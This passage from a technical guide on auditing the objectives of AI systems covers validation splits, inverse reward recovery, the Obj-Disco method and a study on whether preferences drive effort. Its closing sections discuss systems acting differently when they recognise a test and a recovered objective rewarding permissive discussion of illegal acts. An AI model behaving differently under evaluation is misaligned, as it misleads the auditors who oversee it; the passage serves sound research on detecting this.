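| A separate probability for each template | 0.163 | 0.228 |
| One weight for all templates | 0.214 | 0.228 |

Always predicting 50% would score 0.25. Under the random split, the separate probabilities look far better than a single weight. For a new template, the two models make identical predictions, so the separate probabilities don't help. An auditor who used random splits to choose features or the strength of a penalty would therefore tend to pick a model that memorises templates. With only ten templates, the score of 0.228 has a standard error of about 0.04, so it isn't clearly better than 0.25.

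The choice of which clusters to hold out depends on the claim being tested. Claims about new wordings require held-out wordings, while claims about new subjects require held-out templates. The tests in the 2026 preference study held out pairs, but the outcomes in those pairs also appeared in other pairs used for fitting. The tests therefore show that the utilities can predict preferences between new pairings of known outcomes. A model with a separate utility for each outcome can't predict preferences about a new outcome, but a model that uses weights on features can.

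Even a proper split between fitting and test prompts tests only one kind of comparison. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) used eight features, with their squares and products, to fit rewards that distinguish answers by GPT-5.1 from answers by a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B. On prompts not used for fitting, the reward for adult readers scored a random GPT-5.1 answer above a random GPT-OSS-20B answer 83% of the time, compared with 91% for the reward for child readers.

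Wiliński and colleagues then used the rewards to pick the best of 16 GPT-OSS-20B answers. A judge preferred the chosen answer to a random alternative in only 58% of the comparisons it decided. For adults the figure was 54%, with an interval that included 50%. They explain that telling two models apart differs from ranking one model's answers, which were often very similar.

### Objectives that training put there

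If developers trained a system on a known reward, the auditor can compare the recovered objective with that reward. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind. They trained two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. To recover that reward, they fitted a linear reward function to a model's internal representations of text.

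Max-margin inverse reinforcement learning, applied to text toxicity, looks for weights that score non-toxic text above toxic text by as wide a gap as possible. It penalizes a gap in the wrong direction twice as heavily as it rewards an equal gap in the right direction. It does not model choice probabilities, so it provides neither a standard error nor a posterior.

The recovered rewards classified 84.2% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one, although the paper's abstract gives 85% as the maximum. It isn't clear how much of this accuracy came from the trained models' behaviour. Each round of fitting drew 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences from a labelled pool, and the paper describes the aim as learning from "perfect demonstrations". If those sentences were used in place of the trained models' own output, the accuracy mainly shows that the method can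 learn toxicity from labels. Accuracy for the smaller model fell to chance (50%) when the toxicity training had gone badly.

Joselowitz and colleagues also trained models on the recovered rewards, as Bou and colleagues later did with their posterior means. The table shows how likely the models were to produce toxic text in response to a standard set of prompts.

| Reward used in training | 70M model | 410M model |
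|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| Original reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| Reward recovered after poor training | 16.5% | 23.6% |

The result for the smaller model is fairly convincing. For the larger model, even the original reward lowered toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points, so a recovered reward could nearly match it while barely lowering toxicity.

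The fitting run for the smaller model also produced eight rewards that classified text about equally well but assigned different scores. Joselowitz and colleagues describe some as rewarding harmless text and others as punishing toxic text, and suggest choosing whichever suits the task. But adding a constant to a reward can turn one description into the other, so part of this difference may be meaningless. A constant doesn't affect the gap between the average scores of toxic and non-toxic text, divided by the spread of the scores. This gap was about 1.9 standard deviations for the smaller model and 2.7 for the larger.

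### Finding objectives that nobody listed

Toxicity is an easy target when the auditor knows to look for it. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, deal with the case where nobody has a list of features. Their method, Obj-Disco, approximates a training reward by combining a few objectives written in plain language. It needs the reward's scores and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The search has five steps:

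1. Draw a random pool of prompts and keep those where the objectives found so far explain the reward worst, averaged over the checkpoints.
2. Show a language model how the answers to those prompts changed from checkpoint to checkpoint, and ask it to describe the main trend. Each new description is a candidate objective.
3. Have a language-model judge score the answers on each candidate, refit the weights, and select the candidate that most reduces the remaining error.
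4. Keep that candidate only if several judges give similar scores from its description, and if its average score follows a simple curve over training.
5. Repeat until the list reaches the length that the user chose.

To validate Obj-Disco, Chen and colleagues built rewards from three known objectives and used them to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B to summarise posts. They then trained new models on the rewards that Obj-Disco recovered. They measured Model-Fit, which is a new model's average true reward divided by that of a model trained on the true reward. Model-Fit exceeded 90% in every setting, including tests with publicly available reward models whose objectives nobody had specified. Neither of the two simpler methods they tried consistently exceeded 90%.

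Readers should compare the final Model-Fit score with the score at the first checkpoint. If the true reward averages 0.70 before training and 0.75 afterwards, a recovered reward that had no effect on the model would still score 93%. Model-Fit also measures the reward earned, not the accuracy of the recovered weights. If two objectives nearly always rise together, very different weights on them could produce similar models.

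One case study used a model trained on a public reward for helpfulness. One run of Obj-Disco gave a weight of 0.35 to specific, clear advice, 0.27 to longer answers and 0.08 to more permissive discussion of illegal or unethical acts. In 58.8% of 34 runs, Obj-Disco found an objective that a language-model judge flagged as misaligned. Proposing all the objectives at once from a random sample never found one. Choosing from a fixed list of 15 objectives found one in 44.1% of runs, and 34 runs are too few to establish that Obj-Disco is better than choosing from the list. To interpret any of these rates, an auditor would also need to know how often the method flags a harmless reward.

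The intermediate checkpoints seem to help. Obj-Disco found important misaligned objectives in three of four runs when it used the whole series of checkpoints, but in one of four when it used only the first and last.

Human evaluations gave more modest results. Given example answers, participants picked the right objective from four options 39.9% of the time, compared with 25.5% when the examples were random. In another study, participants saw an answer from the original trained model and picked the most similar of four other answers. They chose the answer from the model trained on Obj-Disco's reward 35.6% of the time and the untrained model's answer 20.6% of the time.

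Obj-Disco is mainly a tool for developers, since outside auditors rarely have the checkpoints or the reward scores. In any test with a known objective, failure to recover it may be due to the method or the training, because training on a reward doesn't guarantee that the system will behave as if it were maximising that reward. Even when recovery succeeds, the planted objective may have been simpler than the ones an auditor will meet in practice.

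### Behaviour in a different task

The most demanding test is whether weights estimated from one kind of behaviour predict another kind. Mazeika and colleagues ran a limited version of this test with open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The test was limited because the models were still stating a choice, although in a new format.

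*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. The seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese passages into English. Each prompt promised that if the model's work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in this outcome, with one outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three judge models compared the two pieces of work without seeing the promised outcomes.

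The study compared 75 pairs for each combination of model, task and kind of outcome, or 8,400 pairs in total. The table shows how often the first condition produced the better work, excluding ties. The last column gives the number of combinations of model and task, out of 28, in which the first condition was clearly better.

| Comparison | First condition won | Clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
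| Urging the model to do its best against no such urging | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% | 10 |

Offering a preferred outcome made no detectable difference. The 95% interval for the first row was 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect was probably at most about an eighth that of urging. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't change the result.

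The preferred outcome did, however, win 57.3% of the time in the tenth of pairs with the largest utility gaps, where an effect should be easiest to see. If the roughly 390 pairs were independent, that would be almost three standard errors above one half. But this was the highest win rate among the ten groups, the pairs shared tasks and models, and win rates did not rise steadily as the gap grew. A new experiment using only pairs with large gaps would show whether the effect is real.

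### Two readings of the null result

The utilities may be artefacts of the questions. A model forced to answer A or B thousands of times will produce a ranking if its answers are reasonably consistent, but that ranking need not affect anything else the model does. The study concludes that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes work as incentives.

The other reading is that the task was a poor test of motivation. Developers train assistants to do good work whatever the stakes, so a promised outcome may not increase their effort. The models also had little reason to believe in the sponsor, and the essay prompt told them to focus solely on the topic, which could have encouraged them to ignore the outcome. The effect of urging doesn't rule this out, because urging asks for better work directly. That effect shows only that the models could do better and that the judges could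 tell.

A further comparison counts against the idea that the models simply ignored the promised outcomes. When winning would fund something harmful, their work beat work produced without a promised outcome only 40.5% of the time. However, the researchers picked harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the drop may reflect a milder form of refusal. In the main test, many of the dispreferred outcomes were still good, such as saving one person. Policies were an exception, since the models clearly disfavoured some of the lowest-ranked ones, but larger utility gaps had no significant effect there either.

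The evidence best fits the narrower conclusion that these utilities predict choices but not effort. The study cites Slama and colleagues, also from 2026, who found that preferences predicted donation advice and refusal patterns but had mixed or no effects on task performance. This limit is less surprising if the weights are only an "as if" description of choices, since the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models do not represent how hard a system works. An auditor worried about an agent's actions should test the weights on tasks where the agent must choose between actions with different consequences. The study also excluded the latest frontier models because of cost, so the null result may not extend to them.

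### When the system recognises a test

All of these tests share a weakness: if a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, the weights describe its tested behaviour. Suppose that the assistant in the running example recognises 60% of the prompts as tests. It answers 80% of those cautiously, but only 55% of the others. The overall share of cautious answers is 70%, as observed, and the estimated weight is 0.85. In ordinary use, where nothing looks like a test, the weight would be 0.20. Held-out answers and templates would not reveal the problem if they contained the same mixture of recognised and unrecognised prompts.

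The preference studies are especially vulnerable to this because few users ask an assistant to compare two states of the world and reply with a single letter. The writing prompts in the 2026 study openly described a competition or an evaluation, so its null result also applies to declared tests.

An auditor can treat apparent realism as a feature by writing two versions of each request, one that looks like an evaluation and one that looks like ordinary use, and including a weight for the difference in the fit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in caution from 70% to 60%, the auditor needs about 350 independent judgements of each version. As with other features, varying realism within each template can reduce that number.

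A weight near zero is reassuring only if the realistic version is convincing, because a system might recognise both versions as tests. Asking the system whether it thinks it is being tested helps check this, but a system can recognise a test without acting differently. Comparing the predictions with a sample of real conversations is a more direct check, where privacy rules allow it.

### What to report

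A report on recovered weights should show how much evidence there was and which tests the weights passed. The table sets out a minimum standard and applies it to the running example.

| Item | What to state | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent units | How many separate sources the judgements came from, and the effective sample size | Ten templates; 100 answers worth about 27 independent ones |
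| Clusters | What the judgements in a group share, their correlation, and an interval that allows for it | Same template; ρ = 0.30; average share of caution between 46% and 86% |
| Selection rule | How the auditor chose the comparisons and when to stop | Ten wordings of every template, with no early stopping |
| Prior | The prior or penalty, and how much the estimate moves without it | No prior: 0.85; standard normal prior: 0.81 |
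| Fit test | What the auditor held out, the score, and a baseline | Whole templates; Brier score 0.228, against 0.25 for always predicting 50% |
| Undetermined directions | Which combinations of weights the data could not separate | Caution and anything that all the cautious answers share, such as length |

The auditor should also describe the prompts as the system received them, including any mention of an evaluation, and publish the individual judgements with their cluster labels. Other researchers can then repeat the fit with a different prior, or hold out different clusters, without querying the system again.
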